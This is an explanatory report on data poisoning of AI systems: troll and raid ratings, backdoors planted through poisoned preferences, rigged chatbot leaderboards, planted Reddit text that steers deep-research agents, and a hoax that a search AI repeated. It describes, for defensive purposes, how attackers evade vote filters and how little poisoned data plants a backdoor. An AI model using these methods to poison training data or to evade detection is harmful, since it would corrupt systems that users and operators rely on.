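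A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported results for the filter in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They used 94,428 public thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to build a model that predicted whether people would think a reply was good, with 80.7% accuracy. After they removed users who disagreed too often with the cross-validated predictions, accuracy rose to 82.0%. Using 22,928 ratings from paid labellers instead gave 88.8%, and combining those with the filtered public ratings gave 89.2%.

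The filter therefore helped, but using paid ratings helped much more, even with only a quarter as many. The comparison was somewhat unfair to public raters, because the "right" answers in the test were those on which three paid labellers agreed. Even so, an operator with a limited budget should probably pay for some trusted ratings before building an elaborate filter.

Xu and colleagues also found that people who abuse a chatbot often rate it honestly. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety program had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about 60,000 of 228,000 conversations met this definition. Complaints that a reply was off topic were about as reliable in these conversations as in ordinary ones. Paid labellers thought 36% of the replies that drew this complaint in adversarial conversations were good, compared with 39% in ordinary ones. Likes were less reliable in adversarial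 conversations, where labellers approved of 81% of the liked replies, compared with 92% in ordinary ones.

An operator who discarded every rating from people who swear at the chatbot would lose many genuine complaints.

### When most raters are lying

Cross-validation depends on honest raters setting the pattern, which may not happen in a raid. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, adapted a method from essay marking, where several examiners mark each essay and a statistical model allows for the strict ones. Several users rate each sentence, and the operator then applies latent class analysis, which uses only the pattern of ratings and ignores the text:

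1. Divide the sentences into two groups, A and B, using a rough guess.
2. Estimate how often each user calls the sentences in each group safe.
3. Use those estimates to work out which group each sentence probably belongs to.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

Suppose the analysis finds that 70% of sentences belong to group A and the rest to group B. Ana calls 95% of the sentences in A safe and 5% of those in B, while Bob and Carl each call 5% of the sentences in A safe and 95% of those in B. If Ana rates a sentence safe and the other two rate it abusive, the chance of this pattern is 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 for a sentence in A and 0.05³ ≈ 0.0001 for one in B. The sentence almost certainly belongs to A, although a majority vote would have labelled it abusive.

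It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which group of replies is safe. Bob and Carl are the trolls if A is safe, but Ana is the troll if A is abusive. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe, because a decent chatbot should produce more safe replies than abusive ones. A rater who lies consistently is as informative as an honest one, so the method can then flip Bob's and Carl's labels and use them.

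This assumption fails if most of the rated material is abusive. Ilagan warns that this could happen by chance in a small batch. It could also happen if participants in a raid spent an evening getting a chatbot to produce slurs and rated nothing else, or if the operator asked people to rate only replies that somebody had already reported. The analysis would then reverse nearly every label and treat the honest raters as trolls. An operator could guard against this by adding some sentences whose labels it already knows and checking which group they end up in.

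Ilagan tested the method with 50 simulated users and 200 sentences, each rated by five users. The method was highly accurate even when 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels. In that case a single rating had a 14% chance of being right, so a majority vote of five would have been right about 2% of the time.

The method did badly when the same number of trolls labelled at random, and was sometimes worse than a majority vote. With 45 of the 50 users guessing, there is a 58% chance that none of a sentence's five raters is honest, so the method has very little honest data to use. It therefore works better against a raid in which everyone follows the same instructions than against bored people who label at random.

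The method also needs a lot of cooperation from users. Each user in the experiment had to rate 20 sentences on average, whereas only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users rated anything at all. The analysis needs at least twice as many sentences as users, and it can't include anyone who always gives the same answer. Users would also have to read parts of other people's conversations, which raises privacy problems. Ilagan did not have the computing power to run Ju and colleagues' filters for comparison, so this work doesn't show which method is better against an ordinary mixture of users.

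### Small numbers of poisoned preferences

Chatbots often learn from preferences, in which a person picks the better of two replies, rather than from labels such as "safe". Research on poisoned preferences usually assumes far fewer bad ratings than Ju and colleagues did. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on the models that score chatbots' replies, cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor. (A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.)

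Poisoning a larger share of the data does not guarantee a larger effect. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make two models criticise AI whenever the subject came up by poisoning 10% of the preference pairs. Both models learned to prefer the planted reply in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that a preference affects a model's behaviour indirectly, which makes the result of changing one hard to predict.

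Hillel and colleagues, who planted false claims through thumbs-up ratings, tested whether honest ratings would outweigh the false ones. They mixed 100 bad examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% with no bad examples. The number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the total, as earlier work had suggested.

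The attack was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were bad, it repeated the false claims in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was much easier to plant. With just 200 bad examples out of 2,000, it appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new falsehood. Commercial products may have safeguards that the researchers could not examine.

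Cross-validation is poorly suited to this kind of attack. If only the attacker has rated replies about an invented animal, the filter has no honest ratings on that subject to compare with the false ones. The soft score can also let the attacker through. Someone who rates honestly nine times out of ten might have f = 0.3 for the false rating but g = 0.9 for the rest, giving a score of 0.6, above the cut-off in the earlier example.

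Few pranksters would submit many honest ratings just to get a dishonest one past the filter, but a seller might. An operator can look for subjects where a few accounts supplied most of the ratings, and have a person check those ratings before training.

### Rigged leaderboards

Some of the most detailed research on dishonest voting concerns leaderboards, where a higher rank can bring a company publicity, investment and customers. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength ξ such that

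P(A beats B) = e^ξ_A / (e^ξ_A + e^ξ_B).

A leaderboard isn't a learning system, but its votes are the same kind of data as the preferences used in training.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could identify which model had written a reply more than 95% of the time. In simulations, the attacker could then change the ranking with about a thousand votes. The researchers worked with the Arena's developers, who said at the time that they knew of no real attempts.

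They also designed a filter that compares each voter with honest ones. Suppose honest voters prefer a weak model to a strong one 20% of the time. The probability that an honest voter would prefer it ten times out of ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The filter calculates how unlikely each person's whole voting record is and flags anyone whose record is more unusual than those of 99% of simulated honest voters.

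An attacker can avoid detection by voting in line with the published ranking whenever the model they favour isn't one of the two being compared. To catch these attackers, Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking, so that anyone who copies it repeats its errors. Larger errors expose more attackers but make the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

The 99% threshold will also flag some honest people, about 1,000 if 100,000 of them vote. If 100 cheats vote too and the filter catches them all, more than 90% of the people it flags will still be innocent, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than a ban.

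In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can promote a model with fewer votes by also voting on pairs that don't include it, because lowering a rival's score helps too. In a simulation with 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

Some manipulation involves no dishonest votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) moved one model from 33rd place to 18th in a copy of the leaderboard by adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Every added vote was a copy of a real one, so a filter for dishonest votes would not catch them. The researchers suggest grouping prompts by language or subject and giving each group equal weight. A company can also raise its model's rank by submitting extra copies of another model that its own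 beats more easily than rival models do. Changing how the leaderboard weights wins cut the largest gain from such copies from 15 places to eight, although the average gain rose slightly.

Fleisig and colleagues found that moving a model up two or three places took under 2% of about 100,000 votes, and that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Adding honest voters therefore protects a ranking better than it protected Hillel and colleagues' models. But Min and colleagues needed far less than 2%, perhaps because a few votes can reverse the order of models with almost the same score.

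### Which filter suits which motive

The table matches filters to the patterns that different motives tend to leave in ratings. These matches are partly a matter of judgement because most of the experiments used simulated attackers.

| Rater | Likely pattern | Suitable filter | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual prankster | Plainly wrong ratings and no effort to build a good record | Removing both users and single ratings | Accounts with only one or two ratings |
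| Raid | Many accounts giving the same wrong answer | Latent class analysis, with some known answers | Random answers, or too few ratings per person |
| Careless paid rater | The same answer nearly every time | A check for answers that hardly vary, plus planted questions | Material for which one answer really is nearly always right |
| Seller | Honest ratings except where one product is involved | A test of whether the votes keep helping that product | Spreading the votes over many accounts |
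| Person with a grudge | Honest ratings except against one target | The same test, looking for harm instead of help | Real customers with the same complaint |
| Protester | Plausible errors over a long period | Comparison with trusted ratings on the same subject | Errors that the trusted raters also miss |

Limits on new accounts and delays before votes count make most of these attacks harder, whichever filter the operator uses.

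When an operator runs several filters at once, their mistakes add up. If three filters each remove a different 2% of honest raters, the operator loses 6% of them. A company whose main problem is jokers has little reason to test every customer with a filter designed to catch sellers.

### Counting the honest people a filter removes

People who disagree with the majority may be trolls, but they may also know something the majority doesn't, or come from a group that finds different things offensive. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways to find bad raters on two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers. In one dataset, 19 of the 123 people who judged 350 items for harmful language were spammers. The filters did best when they removed only the 2–4% of people with the lowest scores, which is at most five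 people and leaves at least 14 spammers in the data.

Removing more people mostly removed honest ones who disagreed. In the other set, a survey of 207 online workers that included 40 spammers, none of the filters was more accurate than removing nobody. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A filter that removes people for erratic answers can therefore miss spammers and remove thoughtful people.

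Inconsistent ratings are also weak evidence of bad faith. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores the same people gave to very similar material. In one dataset, 20% of the pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

In a second dataset, the less consistent raters also tended to see less harm. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. An operator who removes inconsistent raters may therefore make a chatbot stricter without intending to. The stricter chatbot might be better, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether models trained on the filtered ratings improve.

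One way to protect minority views is to estimate a separate right answer for each group of raters. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested this on simulated raters, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. As the groups disagreed about more items, older methods increasingly lost the minority's answers, while the new method recovered most of them and still detected spam. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method.

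But the operator has to know which group each person belongs to, and jokers may falsely claim to be in a minority, as some of the surveyed teenagers may have done. If everyone in a raid claimed to be from the same small country, the method could treat the joke as that country's opinion.

An invented example shows how quickly a filter can remove more honest people than trolls. Suppose 1,000 people rate a chatbot's jokes. Forty are mischievous, 160 belong to a minority who honestly find some popular jokes offensive, and 800 are other honest users. The operator removes people who often disagree with the majority:

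| Raters | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mischievous | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Honest minority | 160 | 48 | 112 |
| Other honest users | 800 | 8 | 792 |

The filter catches three-quarters of the mischievous raters, but 56 of the 86 people it removes are honest. This reduces the minority's share of the honest raters from 17% to 12%, so the next version of the chatbot will probably tell more of the jokes the minority dislikes.

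An operator can't know exactly how many sincere accounts its filter removed, but it can estimate the number by hand. It can mix a random sample of the removed accounts with accounts the filter kept, then ask checkers who don't know which are which whether a sincere person could have given each account's ratings. The checkers should include people from the groups most likely to disagree with the majority, or they may mistake sincere disagreement for dishonesty, as the filter can. If they think half the removed accounts were sincere, the operator should loosen the filter or restore those ratings before retraining the model.

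## Checking the web pages that AI systems read for planted jokes

Many AI systems look things up on the web before they answer, so a prankster can reach a chatbot's users by putting a false story on a public web page, without ever using the chatbot. Filters for ratings don't help here because the prankster doesn't rate anything. The operator has to decide which pages to believe, usually within seconds and with nobody reading them.

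A joke on a web page can get into an AI answer through retrieval or training. Retrieval can happen within a day. A search engine's program copies the page, and when somebody asks a question, the search picks out pages that seem to fit and a language model writes an answer from them. Training takes longer. A company downloads an archive of the web, uses programs to filter out junk, and trains a model on what remains. A joke that survives the filtering may affect answers months later, with no link to show where it came from.

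### The rabid vice-president

In June 2026, members of a Reddit group began pretending that the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had died. They said he had caught rabies and bitten Donald Trump, who then died too. In *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, Gray (2026) quotes a post in which the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told Trump that the bite would give him superpowers, citing an article Kennedy had written in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet. The post also gave Vance's year of birth as 2001 and his age as 205. Other members faked screenshots, and commenters discussed the deaths as if they were real.

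WKNA 49, a website that looked like a local broadcaster's, then ran the story. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) reports that the site took the story from the Reddit group and that AI seems to produce much of the site's content. By 25 June, Search Assist, the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, was showing users answers stating that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that Vance had died shortly before.

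According to DuckDuckGo's help page, Search Assist answers always link to one or two sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that this answer had two, the WKNA 49 article and an unrelated ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. The ABC report didn't mention Trump.

One screenshot shows that the answer came in response to the question "when did trump die of rabies". Few genuine pages would match those words, so the question steered the search towards the hoax. Gray reports that the answer also appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. That would be a worse fault, because someone checking the rumour would have found it confirmed.

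DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and planned further updates. Brave, another search engine, had also repeated the story of Vance's death. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, reports Brave's reply that search engines, with or without AI, are not "oracles of truth" and that users should check the sources. The advice is reasonable, but a DuckDuckGo user who clicked on the WKNA 49 link would have found what looked like a local news report of the president's death.

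DuckDuckGo's reliance on other companies' models is a weak excuse, though Dellinger (2026) partly accepts it in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*. Ferdinand (2026), in *When the Internet Lies to AI*, points out that the model may have worked correctly and summarised the false pages it received. A better model might have detected the joke, but the search engine chose the pages.

Ferdinand, who runs a security operations centre, also finds no evidence that any model permanently learned the story. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), however, attributes the error partly to poisoned training data. The links in the answer support Ferdinand's explanation, because they led to material that the search had just found.

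### Who was behind it, and what they wanted

Most accounts call the group r/poisonai. Gray calls it r/poison but describes the same hoax, so this is almost certainly a shortened name for the same group. The forum for the Poison Fountain service, r/PoisonFountain, is separate. r/poisonai had roughly 45,000 members in June. Gray writes that it started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers in August, which fits the June figure if the group grew a little over the summer. But these figures count followers, and only dozens of posts mourned Vance, so far fewer people may have written the hoax.

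The members' motives are harder to establish because they stayed in character. The group described itself as the world's number one source of accurate, verified and trusted information. Gray writes that it presented itself as a place to discuss data poisoning and the programs that collect text for AI. Dellinger describes the campaign as a coordinated attack by anti-AI activists, while Ferdinand and Antipov both call it an experiment. They agree that members hoped to see AI systems repeat nonsense, but disagree about why.

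The posts suggest that amusement was a large part of the members' motive. Members also claimed that blue whales are orange and that watering a brick will grow a house. Someone who only wanted to damage AI systems would do better with dull errors, like those in Poison Fountain's output. The jokes were aimed at the AI industry, though, and some members may also have been angry with it.

### Glue on pizza

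In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, advised people to add glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026).

Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, compares this with an older kind of prank. In 2005, a Google search for "miserable failure" brought up George W. Bush's official biography first, because pranksters had arranged for many pages to link to it with those words. The comparison fits the rabies hoax better than the joke about glue on pizza, because whoever made that joke was writing for other people on Reddit, more than a decade before AI Overviews existed.

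Knowing what pranksters want wouldn't have helped Google predict the glue answer, because there was no open call, no burst of new posts and no audience waiting for a screenshot. An operator that looks only for organised campaigns will miss the enormous number of old jokes on the web.

### How often planted text gets through

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov measured how often this happens with deep-research agents, which are AI systems that split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. When the researchers asked 176 questions on 11 topics, from cancelling a subscription to finding Mexican food in Austin, the agents kept retrieving the same pages. This weakens the protection users should get from many searches, because a single page can matter more. Pages written by ordinary users, mostly on Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of the pages that the three open systems retrieved.

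The researchers didn't want to put false material on the real web, so they altered the search results on their way to the agent. They added about 13 words to the excerpt from one often-retrieved page. The words recommended something invented, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca. The agent could repeat the recommendation only if its search happened to return that page, so

chance of a mention = (chance that the search returns the page) × (chance of a mention if it does).

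| System | Searches returned the altered page | Reports that mentioned the invention when they did | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The middle figures, 38% to 51%, measure how easily planted text persuades an agent that has found it. The last column is closer to the risk for someone who asks about a topic that already has planted text. Most topics presumably have none, so the risk for an average question is lower still.

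Giving the agents more to read didn't solve the problem. In another test, they received whole Reddit threads, and the planted text was at most 4% of what they retrieved. They still mentioned the invention in 30% to 53% of the reports for which the search returned an altered page.

When the search returned the altered page, the systems mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. The researchers suspect that the model treated an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible. All the inventions were believable advertisements, so the study is better evidence about sellers than about pranksters. A model should be less likely to repeat a claim that a vice-president has rabies than one about an invented Mexican restaurant, and the rabies hoax shows only that a model can repeat such a claim.

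404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reported that such a snippet can often manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers didn't attack either company's product, because that would have meant planting text on the live web. They only counted how often the products' reports cited user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of citations for Google's Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% (three out of 748) for OpenAI's Deep Research. The open systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and newer models may be harder to fool.

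After moderators of a supplements forum reported that companies were secretly posting there, the researchers asked the system 460 questions about supplements and similar substances. It found the planted text for 99 of them, and in 46 reports, or 10% of the total, it recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

### Four defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to drop user-written pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, which stopped the planted text from reaching the agent. The agent didn't search for replacements, so its reports averaged 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. Another AI model scored the reports for qualities such as coverage and depth, and the average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

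This trade-off may be less favourable than it looks. The researchers warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. It is a poor measure of whether a report has lost the advice of people who have tried the product. Blocking may also do more harm to systems that read fewer pages, and a list of well-known sites would not have included WKNA 49.

Another defence is to have a language model screen each text before the agent uses it. This would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, or by 7% to 11% if the system screened only user-written pages. The researchers calculated this increase but not how many planted texts the screening would catch. Screening would also reject some honest posts that recommend a brand.

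A filter that takes less compute looks for unnatural language, since some older attacks used garbled strings of words. But the planted text here was slightly more fluent than what real people write on Reddit, so the filter would have tended to remove what real people wrote instead.

The last defence they tested was to check the finished report for anything odd. On a scale where 1 means identical, the manipulated reports had an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 to reports the same systems wrote without planted text. Honest reports on the same topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80 against each other, because a slightly different question changes a report more than one extra restaurant does.

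### Faulty code that looks clean

Companies that build training data have more time to check it than a search engine does, but far more pages to check. Yage Zhang and colleagues, who studied anti-AI forums and the poisoning tools discussed there, collected 2,000 pieces of Poison Fountain's output in August 2026. They checked a sample by hand and found at least one defect, such as broken logic or a nonexistent command, in 66.5% of the code. They then ran all the code samples through the public cleaning pipeline of StarCoder2, an AI model for programming. It accepted 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub.

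Some of the accepted samples were harmless, but not enough to change the conclusion. The pipeline rejected 6.4% of the samples. Even if every rejected sample was defective, and the hand-checked rate holds for the rest,

66.5% − 6.4% = 60.1%

of all the samples were both defective and accepted. The pipeline looks at the form of a file, such as its structure and whether it duplicates another, and doesn't test whether the code does what it should. Form can mislead in the other direction too. A trivial change of format raised the survival rate of meaningless text from another tool from 16.4% to 91.9%.

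A company may not be able to rely on a language model to find the errors. The researchers gave six models the same instructions as their human checkers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the humans was 0.92, while agreement between the models and the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

Passing the pipeline is only one step towards training a model. StarCoder2 learns from code repositories, so somebody would first have to upload the faulty code to one. To check ordinary web pages, the researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that many companies use for training. In six monthly collections from January to June 2026, they found 564 different documents from anti-AI tools. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest came from crawler tarpits, which trap collecting programs in endless generated pages. They also found one tarpit page in FineWeb,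 a published training dataset, but nothing from Poison Fountain.

Fourteen documents are very few. Earlier work cited in the study found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes, but those documents were all examples of the same behaviour. Poison Fountain's errors are all different, and a model that reads about an imaginary baseball team once may learn nothing from it. The study shows that faulty material can get into the archive and through the filters, but not that any model has become worse as a result.

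### Why copies pass for confirmation

The rabies hoax shows how checking a second source, the obvious defence against a false story, can fail. The Reddit posts and the WKNA 49 article agreed because one came from the other. Ferdinand recommends distinguishing the number of pages from the number of independent confirmations.

The difference is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a surprising claim starts with odds of 1 to 100 of being true, and an independent report is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports give

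(1/100) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,

or about a 91% chance that the claim is true. If two of them copied the first, there is only one report to count:

(1/100) × 10 = 0.1,

or about 9%. A system that counts pages will be confident in a story that it ought to reject.

An operator can look for copies by comparing wording, dates, links and unusual details. A later page that adds nothing to an earlier one shouldn't count as a second source. But AI can rewrite a story in seconds, and it may add invented details that look like fresh reporting. Strictly requiring a second independent source would also reject true stories, because many newspapers print the same news agency's report, and a local paper may be the only one to cover a council meeting.

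One way to check a story about a famous person is to look for the other coverage that would exist if it were true. Every major news site would report the death of an American president within minutes, so finding no such report is very strong evidence against the claim. This check works well against pranksters, because they like famous targets. It is much less useful against sellers, who can choose a product that no newspaper covers. It would also have failed with the reporter who invented a hot-dog championship, since nobody else had any reason to write about it.

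### Weighing sources, waiting and spotting jokes

An operator can also give some sources more weight than others. For a death or a medical question, official sources and established news organisations should count for far more than a forum. But the weights should depend on the question, because the same ones would make other answers worse. In the deep-research study, user-written pages came up most often for questions about cancelling a subscription, and the company that sells the subscription may not give the best advice on cancelling it. Weighting will still fail when a false page looks official, as WKNA 49 did, so a new site should not get as much weight as a newspaper just because it is laid out like one.

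If an AI system waits before repeating new claims, other people have time to contradict them. But the rabies posts gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death, and DuckDuckGo was still repeating it on 25 June. If the posts went up at about that time, even a two-week delay would have been too short. A delay would not have stopped the glue joke either, because it was 11 years old. Waiting discourages a prankster who has to remember to check a chatbot, but r/poisonai had thousands of followers, and only one of them had to ask the right question on the right day. A delay also holds back true news. During the delay, a search engine could show links without an AI summary, so that users still get the news and can see who is reporting it.

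Satire is easiest to flag when the satirist admits to it, but the members of r/poisonai insisted that they were serious. They complained that some AI models called their hoax satire anyway. The story contained at least one fairly strong hint, a man born in 2001 who dies at 205. If another site retells the story without the hints, a system may see only the serious version. An operator should therefore apply the satire label to any page that repeats the same claim, which again depends on recognising copies. A one-line joke in a cooking thread may contain no hints at all.

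Operators can't rely on Reddit to remove the jokes. Reddit told Gray that its recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Its policy bans AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, but that ban doesn't cover hoaxes written without AI, such as an invented rabies outbreak. The subreddit r/poisonai was still open in August.

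When none of these checks settles the matter, the system can tell the user how little evidence it has found. "One Reddit post recommends glue" would have been true, and few people would have followed the advice. A statement like that is also less fun to share than a search result that presents the president's death as fact.

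## Moderating feedback channels and responding to raids

A company can decide who uses its own feedback channel, how often, and how soon their contributions change the system, whereas a search engine can't stop people from writing hoaxes on Reddit. These decisions matter most during a raid, when hundreds of people may submit the same false ratings within minutes. The company has to decide beforehand, because many raids end before its staff notice them.

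### How a raid works

Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at Zoombombing*, divide a raid into four phases: call, coordination, delivery and harm. Someone posts a link to the target and asks others to attack it. On 4chan, the request is often just "you know what to do". People reply with passwords, tips and news of what works. They then attack the target together, and some return to the thread to laugh about it.

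The people who raided Time magazine's 2009 online poll explained what they were doing while the raid was still going on. Time had asked the public to rate candidates for the world's most influential person, and one candidate was moot, the founder of 4chan. 4chan users found that loading a web address cast a vote, so a short program could vote repeatedly. Music Machinery's *Inside the precision hack* (2009) describes how they shared these programs and planted voting links on other candidates' fan forums, where visitors voted for moot without knowing it. About a dozen people did the core work, and a thousand or more ran their tools. One program sent 10 million votes in two weeks. The group also charted the voting, so everyone could see the effect.

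Time deleted millions of votes and began to require a secret key. "Needless to say, we were enraged," one organiser said. The group opened a chat room, recruited more people and found the key in Time's voting page. The organiser then got bored and rearranged the top 21 candidates so that their first letters spelled "marblecake, also the game", which combined the name of a chat room with an internet joke. He said they did it "for the lulz".

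Time next added a CAPTCHA, a test that makes visitors type distorted words to show they are human. It stopped the automatic voting at once, and the message soon turned to gibberish. According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), the group had cast tens of millions of votes before the test and only about 200,000 afterwards. But the core dozen took it as a challenge and typed the words by hand, some of them for more than 40 hours, until they had restored the message.

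The group also tried to poison the CAPTCHA's data. The test, reCAPTCHA, showed each visitor one word that it knew and one that scanning software could not read. When people consistently gave the same answer for the unreadable word, reCAPTCHA accepted it and used that word to test later visitors. The raiders typed "penis" for the unreadable words, hoping to make it the accepted answer. Luis von Ahn, who led the project, replied that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million tests a week and gave each word to several random people. Even if all 200,000 of the raiders' answers had arrived in one week, they would have been 0.05% of the total. If three people had to agree (an invented number), the chance that all three were raiders would be

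0.0005³ ≈ 1 in 8 billion.

This protection depends on raiders being unable to choose which words they see. Chatbot users can choose which replies to rate, so a thousand raiders can all rate the same one. An operator can get some of the same protection by showing a disputed reply to randomly chosen users and counting only their answers.

Many calls for a raid fail. In Ling and colleagues' study, 46 of the 100 threads on 4chan that opened with a call to disrupt an online meeting got no reply. In 20 threads, users openly refused, some with the abbreviation NYPA, for "not your personal army".

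Even a raid that catches on may not last. In September 2016, after Google announced machine-learning tools against trolling, a thread on 4chan's /pol/ board proposed poisoning them by using company names in place of racial slurs. Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016), in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, found that the word "google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its normal rate that day. Four days later, the burst had ended. On Twitter, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in only five of three million sampled tweets on its busiest day. The raiders could not see whether they had changed Google's system, which may be one reason they lost interest.

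### Signs that a raid is happening

Hine and colleagues also looked for raids on YouTube, using 19,568 videos that people had linked to on /pol/. They measured the time between every post in a thread and every comment under the linked video, then looked for the most common gap. They did this rather than search for open calls to raid because 4chan can ban people for making them. Suppose people post in the thread at 0, 10 and 30 minutes, and comments appear under the video at 2, 12 and 32 minutes. Three of the nine gaps are two minutes long and no other gap occurs twice, so the comments seem to follow the thread by two minutes.

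Videos whose comments were most closely synchronized with the thread tended to get more hateful comments and to share more commenters with another video. An operator can use all three signals: timing that matches an outside thread, similar content, and accounts that repeatedly appear together. But Hine and colleagues don't claim to identify which videos were raided. A news story could send people to the thread and the video at the same time. *TUBERAIDER* (2023) addresses the related problem of identifying which forum a raid came from, using over 1.1 million videos linked from 4chan and Reddit.

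Automated raids leave clearer traces. In the summer of 2021, attackers flooded streamers' chats with hateful messages on the livestreaming site Twitch. Han, Seering and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Raids on Twitch*, collected 245 million messages from 9,664 popular channels over two weeks and found 60 raids. Half the raided channels faced at least 32 automated accounts, and most raids lasted less than 16 seconds. The accounts sent nearly identical text, and 99.6% of them had names that looked like random letters and numbers.

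Those signals are probably less reliable than they look. Han and colleagues started from a list of suspicious accounts that Twitch users had compiled, then searched for other accounts sending text that was at least 95% similar. A raid in which everyone wrote something different would have been hard to find this way.

Zoombombing gives the least warning. More than 90% of the calls for attacks that Ling and colleagues found were for meetings already in progress, so watching social media for future attacks would have caught very few. Insiders, usually students in the class, seemed to have made 70% of the calls on 4chan and 82% of those on Twitter. Some told the raiders which classmates' names to use, which makes it harder for a teacher to spot intruders in a waiting room. The insider figures may be a little high, because the researchers counted anyone who supplied a password as an insider, and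 someone could have copied it from elsewhere. An operator should still expect some raiders to hold old, genuine accounts. If it runs a private feedback form for selected testers, it can give each tester a personal link that only one person can use at a time, as Ling and colleagues recommend for meetings.

A burst of similar complaints can come from honest users as well as from a raid. If an update breaks a chatbot's arithmetic, thousands of people will report it on the same afternoon, and many will come from a Reddit thread about it. Before discarding any complaints, staff should check whether they are true by asking the chatbot the same question.

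### Six controls

The table lists what each control does well and how an operator can tell that it has stopped working. The entries are partly judgement, since few of these controls have had a proper trial on an AI feedback channel.

| Control | Whom it frustrates most | Cost to honest users | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age and rate limits | Casual pranksters and automated raids | Newcomers have no say, and keen users reach the limit | Floods from older accounts, or many accounts that stop just below the limit |
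| Delay before feedback takes effect | People who want a quick laugh | Real faults last longer | The same accounts come back when the delay ends |
| Hiding the effect from the contributor | People who want a score or an audience | Nobody learns whether a correction helped | Raiders post results from second accounts |
| Quiet reversal | People who want a lasting trophy | Honest contributions may disappear too | The same material returns within days |
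| Bans | Sellers, and anyone else whose account is worth keeping | Innocent people lose access | New accounts send the old text |
| Pausing learning | Anyone who wants to change the system | Every correction waits | Bad answers continue, or the raid resumes at the restart |

Rate limits remove most of a raid's influence with little effect on honest users, while account-age limits can exclude many of them. In an invented example, 20,000 honest users send one rating each in a day and 500 raiders send 100 each. The raiders supply 50,000 of the 70,000 ratings, or 71%. A limit of five ratings a day reduces this to 2,500 out of 22,500, or 11%, without affecting any honest user. Now suppose that 80% of the raiders and 10% of the honest users have accounts less than a week old. Also refusing ratings from these accounts brings the raiders' share below 3%, but it removes 2,000 honest ratings along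 with 2,000 false ones.

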